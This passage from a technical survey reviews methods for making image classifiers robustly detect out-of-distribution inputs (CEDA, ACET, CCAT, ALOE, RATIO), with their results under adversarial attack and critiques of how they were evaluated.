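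Kang and colleagues traced this to the hidden layers. Unfamiliar inputs aligned less closely with the directions that the weights respond to, so the signal weakened from layer to layer and the constant terms dominated the output. The theorem concerns inputs of ever larger size, where the signal outweighs those constants. However, most of the test inputs Kang and colleagues used showed known classes under changed conditions, and adversarial inputs did not follow the pattern. A classifier can therefore have fairly low confidence on unfamiliar inputs on average and still be very confident about images found by a gradient search, which is the case ACET addresses.

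### From noise to the worst point near it

Hein and colleagues started with a simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). Its loss is the average of

L(x, y) over the training data, plus λ · log maxₖ pₖ(z) over noise images z.

L is the usual cross-entropy. The second term is the logarithm of the confidence on the noise, which is lowest when all K classes have probability 1/K. The paper describes the training as enforcing uniform labels on the noise, so CEDA is essentially outlier exposure with noise in place of real images. The paper sets λ to 1, so half of every training batch is noise.

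Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half had uniformly random pixels. Hein and colleagues blurred both kinds by varying amounts, since real images also have smooth areas, and then stretched the contrast back to the full range. They preferred noise because it requires no guess about which outliers the classifier will be given. It also almost never coincides with a real image, which avoids giving the same input two conflicting labels.

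Goodfellow's experiment in 2014 had already shown the weakness of plain noise, since a single gradient step from a noise image still fooled the trained network. ACET therefore replaces the noise image in the loss with the worst point near it:

ACET trains a classifier to minimize the average loss L(x, y) over the training data plus λ times the average of maxᵤ log maxₖ pₖ(u) over noise images z. Here pₖ(u) is the probability the classifier assigns to class k, and the outer maximum runs over all images u whose pixels each differ from z by at most 0.3.

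Each training step draws a batch of real images and an equal number of noise images. PGD then changes each noise image in 40 steps of 0.0075 to raise the network's confidence. A pixel that moves in the same direction at every step just reaches the limit of 0.3. The weights are then updated to fit the real images' labels and to lower confidence on the altered noise images. As in standard adversarial training, PGD runs again for every batch, and the amount of computation is similar.

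The radius of 0.3 is almost ten times the 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues allowed around real photographs. A change that large could obscure what a photograph shows, but noise has no label to preserve, and the altered noise images that Hein and colleagues inspected still looked nothing like the training images.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Hein and colleagues trained the same type of network in three ways and chose the settings without using test outliers. To create adversarial noise, they ran 200 steps of PGD against each trained network, within the same radius of 0.3. The table gives average confidence and, for two of the networks, the AUROC when confidence is used to detect outliers. The ImageNet photographs exclude classes similar to those in CIFAR-10.

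| Test images | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, CEDA | Confidence, ACET | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 | – | – |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.999 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 | 0.850 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.852 |
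| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 | 0.872 | 0.858 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 | 0.858 | 0.859 |

CEDA lowered the network's confidence on noise images to the minimum, which is 0.1 for ten classes, but the search still found images near the noise with an average confidence of 0.985. With ACET, that average was only 0.112. The digit networks of 2014 had failed this kind of test.

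ACET slightly lowered the error rate on CIFAR-10, to 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for both ordinary training and CEDA. This is probably not a general effect, because the error rate rose slightly on MNIST (from 0.51% to 0.66%) and on CIFAR-100 (from 31.97% to 32.24%).

Among real outliers, detection improved greatly only for house numbers. Most of that improvement came from the noise rather than the gradient search, since CEDA, which omits the search, reached an AUROC of 0.978. Neither method made much difference on the other photographs, and detection of CIFAR-100 images and classrooms became slightly worse.

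CIFAR-100 images look much like CIFAR-10 images, whereas blurred noise shares little with either. An image of an unknown animal is probably much closer to the training photographs, where the other half of the loss rewards high confidence, than to any noise image. The pattern was similar for the digit classifier, whose AUROC ACET raised from 0.972 to 0.998 on pictures of clothing but only from 0.883 to 0.912 on handwritten letters, some of which look exactly like digits.

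Noise seems to be a poor substitute for outliers that resemble the training data, however thoroughly PGD searches around it. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) later found that outlier exposure, which uses real images, raised the AUROC of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.873 to 0.953.

The search does help in some cases. For a classifier trained on house numbers, the AUROC for detecting classroom photographs as outliers was 0.945 with ordinary training, 0.984 with CEDA and 0.997 with ACET. These outliers are easier to separate from the known classes because they are whole scenes rather than digits on walls.

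Even the gain on house numbers may depend on training details. Meinke and Hein also trained a close variant of ACET that started from uniform noise and used the same radius. It distinguished CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.958 for their ordinary network. Its error rate was also higher, at 7.1% against 5.6%. The variant was not an exact replication, since the original noise was blurred and partly made from shuffled images. Still, the ordinary network did better in this comparison, so the original improvement from 0.850 to 0.981 is weaker evidence for ACET than it first appears.

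### How far the low confidence extends

To test the theorem's prediction, Hein and colleagues took 10,000 images of uniform noise and looked for the smallest factor α by which they had to multiply each image for the network's confidence to reach 99.9%. They then clipped the scaled images to valid pixel values and counted how many the network still classified with more than 95% confidence.

| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Overconfident after clipping, ordinary | Overconfident after clipping, ACET |
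|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

High confidence always returned at some scaling factor. ACET made the typical factor about five times larger on CIFAR-10 but did not change it on CIFAR-100. MNIST was the only dataset where the factor was so large that the return of high confidence hardly matters in practice.

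The clipped images are valid but odd, with nearly nine in ten pixel values at the maximum when the scaling factor is 8.1. Ordinary networks were overconfident about almost all of them, whereas three of the four ACET networks were overconfident about few or none. ACET thus works much better inside the range of valid images than outside it, even on CIFAR-100, where the scaling factor stayed the same.

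It is less clear that ACET covers that whole range. Meinke and Hein used PGD to attack their noise-trained variant within a region of a different shape, which allows larger changes in the directions in which training images vary most. For 64.5% of the noise images, the attack found a point with higher confidence than the network's median on real CIFAR-10 images. Training had lowered the network's confidence inside the region it searched, which overlapped little with the new one. When ACET was retrained around real images instead of noise, it withstood the same attack on CIFAR-10.

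The confidence of 0.112 on adversarial noise is also only the highest that one kind of search found. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, point out that networks trained for low confidence can have a gradient of exactly zero around outliers. PGD then has no direction to follow and can miss a high-confidence image nearby.

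Hein and colleagues also tested ACET on ordinary adversarial examples, made from real test images. ACET had never trained on such examples, and its loss rewards high confidence on the original images. It still lowered average confidence from 1.00 to 0.63 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Hein and colleagues had hoped for some effect because adversarial examples typically lie slightly off the set of natural images.

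The drop was too small to make confidence a useful detector of adversarial examples. The AUROC rose from 0.034, where the network was almost always more confident about an attacked image than a real one, to 0.512, which is about chance. It was 0.778 for the house-number classifier but only 0.267 for the CIFAR-100 classifier. Training for low confidence around noise also lowers confidence on adversarial examples to some extent, but a method meant to reject adversarial examples would have to train on them.

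### Changes to the architecture

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could remove high confidence far from the data. Replacing ReLUs with smooth units is not enough by itself. The theorem doesn't automatically extend to smooth units, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured the output of a network of GELUs, a common smooth alternative, and found that it kept growing on both sides, even though a single GELU grows linearly on one side and flattens towards zero on the other.

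Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, has a stronger effect. If it follows the first linear layer, a large common factor α cancels out, and the logits approach values that depend only on the direction of the input. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such layer anywhere in a fully connected network keeps its expected output bounded for every input. Without one, some training sets make the output grow indefinitely.

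The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on a squared-error loss, not classifiers trained with cross-entropy. It also depends on which weights training reaches, since Ziomek and colleagues show that other weights can fit the training data equally well and still give unbounded outputs. Even bounded logits can produce high confidence, since with two classes a difference of 7 between the logits is enough for 99.9%.

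Another approach replaces each single weight with a range of plausible values and averages the predictions, as Bayesian neural networks do. In the one-feature model with weight 2, suppose the weight has a standard deviation of s. The averaged probability of class 1 is then approximately

p₁ = sigmoid(2x / √(1 + (π/8)·s²·x²)).

For large x, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow in proportion to x, so the confidence levels off below 1:

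| Standard deviation s | Confidence at x = 1 | Confidence far away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proved such a limit on confidence for two-class ReLU networks, even if only the last layer's weights have a spread. The approximation doesn't move the decision boundary, so accuracy doesn't change. But the limit can be close to 1, and a larger spread also lowers confidence on the training data, as the table shows.

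A second paper from the same group, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), removed the remaining overconfidence. Confidence levels off above the uniform value because the output's variance grows only with the square of the distance from the data. The new method adds the equivalent of infinitely many ReLU units, whose variance is negligible near the data but grows with the cube of the distance. The denominator then outgrows the numerator, and confidence falls to 1/K for any number of classes. The method works on a Bayesian network that is already trained.

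Meinke and Hein reached the same limit without Bayesian weights by building the averaging formula p(k | x) = r·c(k | x) + (1 − r)/K into the classifier. The term c is the ordinary network's output, and r is a separate estimate of the probability that x is in-distribution. As r approaches 0, the final prediction becomes uniform over the K classes, however confident the ordinary network is.

They calculated r from two mixtures of 100 bell curves each, one fitted to the training data and one to a large collection of web images. The curves for the web images must be wider, so their density falls more slowly with distance and r goes to 0 far from the data. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for ordinary training. As a side effect, 5.3% of real CIFAR-10 test images received a confidence below 11%, which is practically the same as no prediction.

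Meinke and colleagues replaced the bell curves with a small second network that separates training images from outliers. Its output weights are all negative and multiply ReLU values, which are never negative, so these values can only push r towards 0 as they grow with distance. Confidence is therefore provably low in every direction where at least one of the values keeps growing, and the researchers found no direction where this condition failed. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network.

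They also compared this design with several networks trained for low confidence. The tests started from CIFAR-100 images and moved ever farther away in random directions. Nearly all the other networks eventually reached maximal confidence. The one that did not was trained with certified bounds on its confidence, a method from *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). In every direction tested, its last hidden layer had switched off entirely, so its output was constant. This is the exception that Hein's theorem allows, but it is not guaranteed in other directions.

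Guaranteeing low confidence far from the training data does little to help detect outliers close to it. Meinke and colleagues note that the version with bell curves had outperformed outlier exposure only on very distant inputs such as uniform noise. Their own design reached an AUROC of 0.898 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, slightly below the 0.911 of outlier exposure.

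## 2019–2020: confidence that falls with distance from each training example (CCAT)

ACET lowered confidence around noise images but did little to help detect adversarial examples based on real images. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT), Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) start the gradient search at the training images instead. They train a classifier to be less confident the further an attack moves an image from the original, then reject any image for which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold.

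### Inside and outside the ball

Standard adversarial training trains a network to give the original label, with full confidence, to every image within ε of a training image, a set called a ball. The loss doesn't constrain predictions outside the ball, and high confidence is hard to extend outwards because another class eventually begins. Stutz and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks often switch to a wrong class just beyond the ball's edge, also with high confidence. They trained a network on MNIST with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Attacks of that size fooled it on 1.7% of the test images, while attacks of up to 0.4 fooled it on all of them.

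Balls around images of different classes can also overlap. Adversarial training then trains the classifier to predict two different labels for the same point, both with full confidence. This may be one reason why adversarial training reduces accuracy.

A uniform output avoids both problems because it is reasonable both far from the data and halfway between two classes. Stutz and colleagues tested this by gradually blending a handwritten 2 into a 7. The CCAT network's confidence dropped soon after the start and rose again only close to the 7. An adversarially trained network stayed confident throughout, even on the meaningless mixtures in the middle.

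### One round of training

CCAT changes two things in standard adversarial training, the attack and the label. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images and leave half of them unaltered, with their ordinary labels.
2. For every other image x with class y, use PGD to look for the change δ within the ball that gives some wrong class the highest possible probability, max p_k(x + δ) over all classes k other than y.
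3. Compute a weight from the size of the change, where ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel:

λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)^ρ

4. Label the altered image with a mixture of the true class and the uniform target. The true class gets probability λ + (1 − λ)/K and each other class gets (1 − λ)/K.
5. Update the weights on both halves with the cross-entropy loss.

The usual attack lowers the probability of the true class. This works poorly against CCAT because the attack can stop at an image where all ten classes have about 10% probability, which the threshold rejects. On MNIST, the usual attack changed the network's prediction for every test image, but none of the altered images passed the threshold. An attacker needs a wrong answer with high confidence, so CCAT trains against an attack that searches for one.

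The exponent ρ sets how quickly the label becomes uniform. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10. For a change of half the radius, λ is 0.5¹⁰ = 1/1024, or about 0.001. With ten classes, the true class then gets 10.09% and each of the others 9.99%. The label is practically uniform well before the edge:

| Size of change, as a share of ε | λ | True class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
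| 0.01 | 0.904 | 91.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 41.4% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 10.09% | 9.99% |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

With ρ = 1, the true class would still get 55% at half the radius. A larger ρ makes the target drop steeply and then stay almost flat near the edge of the ball, in the hope that the network will continue this flat, uniform output outside it. On CIFAR-10, raising ρ from 1 to 10 cut the share of successful attacks from 72.4% to 63.0%. On SVHN the best exponent was 6, but Stutz and colleagues found that 10 worked better against new kinds of attack.

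CCAT used a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. A tenth of the 0.03 radius is less than one step on the 0–255 pixel scale, yet the training label for a change of that size gives the true class a probability of only 41%. RCAD (2022) instead lowers confidence on images changed by a single large gradient step.

After training, the threshold is set on 1,000 held-out images so that it accepts 99% of the unaltered images the network classifies correctly. The resulting threshold is 0.85 on MNIST, about 0.6 on SVHN and 0.40 on CIFAR-10.

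### Two points inside each other's ball

Stutz and colleagues support their argument about overlapping balls with an example in which all the data lie at two points on a line, x = 0 and x = ε. A share p₀ of the data lies at 0 and always belongs to class 2. The rest lies at ε and always belongs to class 1. A perfect classifier exists, but each point is inside the other's ball.

Let a be the lead of class 1 over class 2 in the logits at x = 0, and b the same lead at x = ε. The expected loss of standard adversarial training is

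p₀ · max(log(1 + eᵃ), log(1 + eᵇ)) + (1 − p₀) · max(log(1 + e⁻ᵃ), log(1 + e⁻ᵇ)).

The first maximum depends on the larger of a and b, and the second on the smaller. Any gap between a and b increases the loss, so the best solution has a = b = log((1 − p₀)/p₀). The classifier then predicts the more common class at both points. If p₀ is 0.7, it predicts class 2 everywhere with 70% confidence and gets 30% of the data wrong. Leaving half of each batch unaltered doesn't change this solution.

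CCAT gives the altered inputs uniform labels because the other point is a full radius away. At x = 0, 70% of the training examples are real members of class 2 and 30% are altered inputs from the other point. Averaging the labels gives class 2 a probability of 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 85%. At x = ε, class 1 gets 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 65%, so CCAT classifies both points correctly. In general, it makes no errors in this example as long as λ(ε) is below both p₀/(1 − p₀) and (1 − p₀)/p₀. This condition is met because the formula above always gives λ(ε) = 0.

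Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT can be accurate and robust where standard adversarial training cannot, but their proposition covers only errors on unaltered inputs, so it shows accuracy but not robustness. An attacker can still move an input from 0 to ε, where the classifier assigns it to class 1 with the same 65% confidence as a real member. A threshold above 65% would stop this attack, but it would also reject every real member of class 1, or 30% of the data. No classifier can do better when the classes are this close, because the altered input and the real one are identical.

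### Seven attacks and one threshold

The main measure is robust error, the share of wrong answers among test images whose original or attacked version passes the confidence threshold. All the networks compared, including the ordinary and adversarially trained ones, could reject images that fell below the threshold.

For each kind of change, Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks on 1,000 test images, with up to 50 restarts and up to 5,000 steps. Some attacks used the network's gradients and others only its outputs. For each image, they counted only the attacked version with the highest confidence. This is much stricter than averaging over attacks, because the network has to withstand every attack on each image.

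CCAT trained only on L∞ attacks, which limit the largest change to any pixel. The unseen attacks included L∞ attacks of twice the size and attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change (L2), the total size of all changes (L1) or the number of changed pixels (L0). Another attack could repaint a border three pixels wide. The table compares CCAT with adversarial training that also leaves half of each batch unaltered.

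| Test | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on unaltered images, no rejection | 3.4% | 2.9% | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| L∞, 0.03 (seen) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L1, 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| L0, 10 pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
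| Repainted border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |
| Attacked noise accepted | 86.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

An ordinary network misclassified 8.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so CCAT avoided most of the accuracy loss that adversarial training causes. Against the attack used in training, CCAT did better than adversarial training on SVHN but worse on CIFAR-10. Its clearest advantage was against L2, L1 and L0 attacks, which fooled the adversarially trained networks on most images.

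The gain is smaller if an attacker can choose among all the unseen attacks for each image. On SVHN, CCAT's robust error was then 61.1%, compared with 99.9% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it was 94.8%, compared with 99.2%. Most of the CIFAR-10 failures came from the larger L∞ attacks, and CCAT's error was 77.6% without them.

All of CCAT's robustness comes from rejection. With the threshold removed, attacks of the kind used in training fooled it on 91.0% of the SVHN images and 95.0% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 56.9% and 61.3% for adversarial training. Adversarial training would therefore be the better choice for a system that must always give an answer. Raising the share of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images that the threshold rejected from 1% to 5% only reduced robust error on the seen attack from 68.4% to 66.0%.

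CCAT's result on attacked noise is striking because CCAT, unlike ACET, never trained on noise. But the CIFAR-10 test changed each noise pixel by at most 0.03, a tenth of the distance that ACET allowed. A detector that compares a network's internal features with those of the training data also did well, accepting 0.0% of the attacked noise on SVHN and 2.4% on CIFAR-10, although it failed on most adversarial examples made from real images.

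### Low error by rejecting noisy photographs

Stutz and colleagues also tested CCAT on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and noise. The images still belong to the classes used in training, so this tests accuracy under changed conditions. The average error among accepted images across the corruptions was 8.5% for CCAT, 12.3% for an ordinary network and 16.2% for half-clean adversarial training.

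This looks like an improvement, but on average CCAT rejected 28% of the corrupted images, and some kinds almost completely:

| Corruption | Rejected by CCAT | CCAT's error without rejection | Ordinary network's error without rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 84.9% | 17.7% |
| Shot noise | 100% | 84.5% | 13.7% |
| Speckle noise | 100% | 83.0% | 13.8% |
| Impulse noise | 99.9% | 61.0% | 14.5% |
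| Glass blur | 68.9% | 31.8% | 43.1% |

Each of the four kinds of noise counts as an error of 0.0% in CCAT's average, although CCAT accepted almost none of the noisy images. On three of the four, its classifications were close to random guessing, which gives an error of 90% with ten classes. The ordinary network classified more than 80% of the same images correctly.

Excluding the five corruptions in the table, the average error among accepted images is about 10.5% for CCAT and 10.0% for the ordinary network. The whole improvement therefore comes from corruptions where CCAT rejected most or all of the images. Stutz and colleagues present the rejection of noise as a success, since noise resembles the adversarial changes used in training. That may be fair for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but CCAT made the classifier much less accurate on noise.

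### How hard an attacker has to search

CCAT's measured robustness depends heavily on how much effort goes into the attack. The table shows robust error on SVHN for the attack that maximises confidence in a wrong class. This version of the attack keeps a step only if it raises that confidence, and otherwise tries a smaller step.

| Attack | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps from the original image | 38.4% | 4.0% |
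| 200 steps from the original image | 46.2% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 steps from the original image | 49.9% | 22.8% |
| 2,000 steps from the original image | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| 2,000 steps from a random start | 51.8% | 5.2% |
| All seven attacks, 84 restarts | 56.0% | 39.1% |

A 40-step attack would have made CCAT look almost ten times as robust as adversarial training. One long search against adversarial training found nearly all the adversarial examples that the attacks found together. The best single search against CCAT reached 23.6% and the next best only 13.7%, so different searches succeeded on different images.

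Stutz and colleagues take this as a sign that CCAT is harder to "crack", but it is also a reason to trust CCAT's figures less. Any attack gives only a lower bound on the true robust error, and a bound that keeps rising with more searches is probably still too low. A likely cause is that CCAT trains for a nearly flat output over most of the ball, which leaves PGD with almost no gradient to follow. The same problem can keep PGD from finding high-confidence images around outliers. The risk of underestimating error in this way was already familiar, because Carlini and Wagner had defeated ten detection methods in 2017 with attacks adapted to each.

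### Detection implies classification at half the distance

A theorem offers another way to check such claims. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector could, in principle, build a robust classifier from it. Suppose that for some image x, a detector accepts the original and classifies it correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within distance ε. A new classifier without a reject option can then handle any attacked version x′ within ε/2 of x:

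1. Run the detector on x′. If it accepts x′, use its answer, which must be correct.
2. If it rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts. At least one exists, because the original x is that close and the detector accepts it.
3. Use the detector's answer for the image found. This image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the answer must be correct.

The new classifier is therefore at least as robust at ε/2 as the detector is at ε. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε.

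The search in step 2 is far too slow for practical use. In theory, slow classifiers might be much more robust than fast ones, in which case a strong detector would not be surprising. Tramèr doubts that slow classifiers have this advantage, because the robustness of current classifiers seems limited by training data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. Results from methods with mathematical guarantees fit the factor of two well. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed accuracy was 39% for a classifier against perturbations of 4/255 and 37% for a detector against perturbations of 8/255.

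Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier much more robust than the best known, usually because the tests had not included adaptive attacks. One of the 12 was Grosse's detector with an extra class, which Carlini and Wagner had already broken.

CCAT was not among the 14, but the same check is easy to apply, and its CIFAR-10 results look plausible. A robust error of 68.4% at a distance of 0.03, or about 8/255, implies a classifier with roughly 32% accuracy at 4/255, well below the best known accuracy of about 79%. For L2 attacks, CCAT's result implies about 48% accuracy at a distance of 1, which is between the best known accuracies of 66% at 0.85 and 36% at 1.35.

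CCAT's robust error of only 0.3% on MNIST against L2 changes of up to 3 is more suspicious. Tramèr also counts rejected originals as errors, which adds about one percentage point. The total implies a classifier with an error of little more than 1% at a distance of 1.5. In Stutz's tests, attacks at that distance fooled the best adversarially trained network on 8.5% of the images. Either CCAT includes an unnoticed advance in robust classification, or stronger L2 attacks would succeed more often.

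### A stronger attack in 2023

A result can pass Tramèr's check and still be wrong. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) retrained CCAT with its original settings and attacked it with a stronger method. Their main attack runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the most confident result. Each search maximises the logarithm of its class's probability, which still has a useful slope when the probability is close to zero.

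The table gives robust accuracy, which is the share of images where the network classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every attacked version found. The last column shows results for adversarial training with the same kind of confidence threshold.

| Dataset and largest change per pixel | CCAT, Stutz's attack | CCAT, Chen's attacks | Adversarial training, Chen's attacks |
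|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (seen) | 88.5% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| SVHN, 8/255 (seen) | 64.1% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 5.5% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (seen) | 43.7% | 27.7% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% | 10.5% |

CCAT lost its advantage on SVHN, and on CIFAR-10 it did far worse than adversarial training against the attack seen in training. MNIST was the only dataset where CCAT still generalised to larger changes. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023), which uses CCAT as its comparison method, describes it as reliably rejecting large changes, but these results contradict that for colour images.

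Any attack that succeeds is a real failure of the network, even though Chen and colleagues were also promoting a rival method. A more important limit is that they tested only L∞ attacks, while CCAT's largest reported gains were against L2, L1 and L0 attacks. It is unclear whether those gains would survive a comparable search.

They also object to counting every rejection of an altered image as a success. For 99.3% of the MNIST test images, they found a change of at most 0.02 per pixel that made CCAT reject the image, although it rejected only 1.82% of the originals. This follows from the training labels, which at a distance of 0.02 (one fifteenth of the radius) give the true class a probability of 0.55, far below Stutz's MNIST threshold of 0.85.

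An attacker who only wants to stop a system from working can exploit this. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a person to step in. When they counted rejections as errors, changes of up to 5% of the limit used in training raised CCAT's error to 92.6% on MNIST and 100% on SVHN and CIFAR-10. On the colour images, such a change is less than half a step on the 0–255 scale. Adversarial training's error hardly changed, at 8.5% on MNIST, 53.9% on SVHN and 50.1% on CIFAR-10.

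*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) likewise found CCAT too sensitive to small changes, including random ones. Its proposed remedy was to pass the images that CCAT rejects to a second, adversarially trained classifier, which can classify or reject them. The combination rejected far fewer images than CCAT alone and classified more adversarial examples correctly.

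## 2020–2026: training detectors on perturbed outliers

CCAT trains a classifier to be less confident on slightly perturbed images of its own classes, so an attacker can make it reject those images by perturbing them. From 2020, other researchers also trained classifiers to avoid this failure. They perturbed images of known classes but kept the original labels, and they perturbed outliers and labelled them with the uniform target or an extra class. The classifier should then distinguish images of known classes from outliers even after an attacker has perturbed both.

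### Two ways to fool a detector

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a traffic-sign recognition system to illustrate two errors a detector can make under attack. An outlier attack alters an input that is not a traffic sign, such as a mailbox, until the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it a stop sign. An inlier attack alters a real stop sign until the detector rejects it and the system fails to act on it.

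Both attacks are easy against a detector based on confidence. The inlier attack uses PGD to lower the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the uniform target, so that all classes look about equally likely. The outlier attack uses PGD to lower the entropy of the output, which concentrates the probability on fewer classes. Outlier exposure offers little protection because its loss covers only the outlier images, not their neighbours. On CIFAR-10, changes of at most 1/255 per pixel cut its AUROC from 0.985 to 0.251 and raised the share of outliers it accepted (FPR95) from 4.5% to 99.99%.

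AUROC can fall below 0.5, the value for chance, when an attacker alters both familiar images and outliers. Suppose a detector gives every familiar image a score of 0.9 and every outlier 0.5, and an attack can shift any score by 0.3. Altering only the familiar images lowers their scores to 0.6, still above the outliers' 0.5. Altering only the outliers raises their scores to 0.8, still below 0.9. Altering both puts the outliers, at 0.8, above the familiar images, at 0.6, and AUROC drops from 1 to 0. Robustness to an attack on one side is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attack on both. A detector that gave every input the same score would keep an AUROC of 0.5 under any attack, so a robust detector has to stay above 0.5.

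Chen and colleagues count a slightly altered photograph of a known class as in-distribution, even if the alteration fools the classifier. CCAT and the detectors of 2017 are instead meant to reject such images. To support their view, Chen and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with changes of up to 1/255 and found that nine detectors flagged only 4% to 13% of the resulting images. This result can't settle whether detectors should flag such images, but when nobody can see the change, it seems reasonable to want the right class rather than a rejection.

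### Perturbing both sides during training

Chen and colleagues' method is ALOE, short for adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure. It minimises the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y) over the training data, plus λ · max L(θ, x′ + δ, U) over a set of outliers x′.

U is the uniform target, and both maxima range over changes δ of at most 1/255 per pixel. The first part is standard adversarial training. The second adds a gradient search to outlier exposure, which makes it close to ACET with real images in place of noise. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and drew the outliers from the same collection of 80 million web images that Hendrycks and colleagues used.

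They also trained networks with only some of the images perturbed, or none. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 classifiers, averaged over six sets of test outliers, with both the CIFAR-10 test images and the outliers attacked.

| Training | Images perturbed in training | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | FPR95, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.916 | 0.103 | 99.98% |
| Outlier exposure | None | 0.985 | 0.251 | 99.99% |
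| Adversarial training | Known classes | 0.872 | 0.667 | 98.4% |
| Adversarial training plus outlier exposure | Known classes | 0.978 | 0.784 | 88.9% |
| ALOE | Known classes and outliers | 0.983 | 0.913 | 54.0% |

Chen and colleagues report an improvement of 58.4 AUROC points, from 0.343 for outlier exposure to 0.927 for ALOE. This comparison uses a slightly different pair of detectors, both of which also apply the test-time adjustment of Liang, Li and Srikant, which nudges each image towards higher confidence. Most of the gap comes from comparing a defended network with an undefended one. Perturbing the outliers as well as the known classes accounts for about 13 points in the table.

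Even with an AUROC of 0.913, ALOE accepted 54% of the attacked outliers. On CIFAR-100, it accepted 92%, with an AUROC of 0.612. These attacks were very small, and when Chen and colleagues allowed larger changes of up to 4/255, ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.755.

*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) combines standard adversarial training with ACET, which gives almost the same loss function. Its method, RATIO, limits the Euclidean length of a perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, and allows larger perturbations to outliers than to images from known classes. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 1 for outliers and either 0.25 or 0.5 for known classes.

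The table shows results for the two halves separately and together, using the smaller limit for known classes. Attacked AUROC is measured after replacing each outlier with the image found within a distance of 1 that makes the network most confident, while leaving known-class images unchanged. Robust accuracy is the share of known-class images that the network still classifies correctly after changes of length 0.5.

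| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.965 | 0.087 |
| Adversarial training | 94.0% | 65.0% | 0.927 | 0.420 |
| ACET with web images | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.947 | 0.819 |
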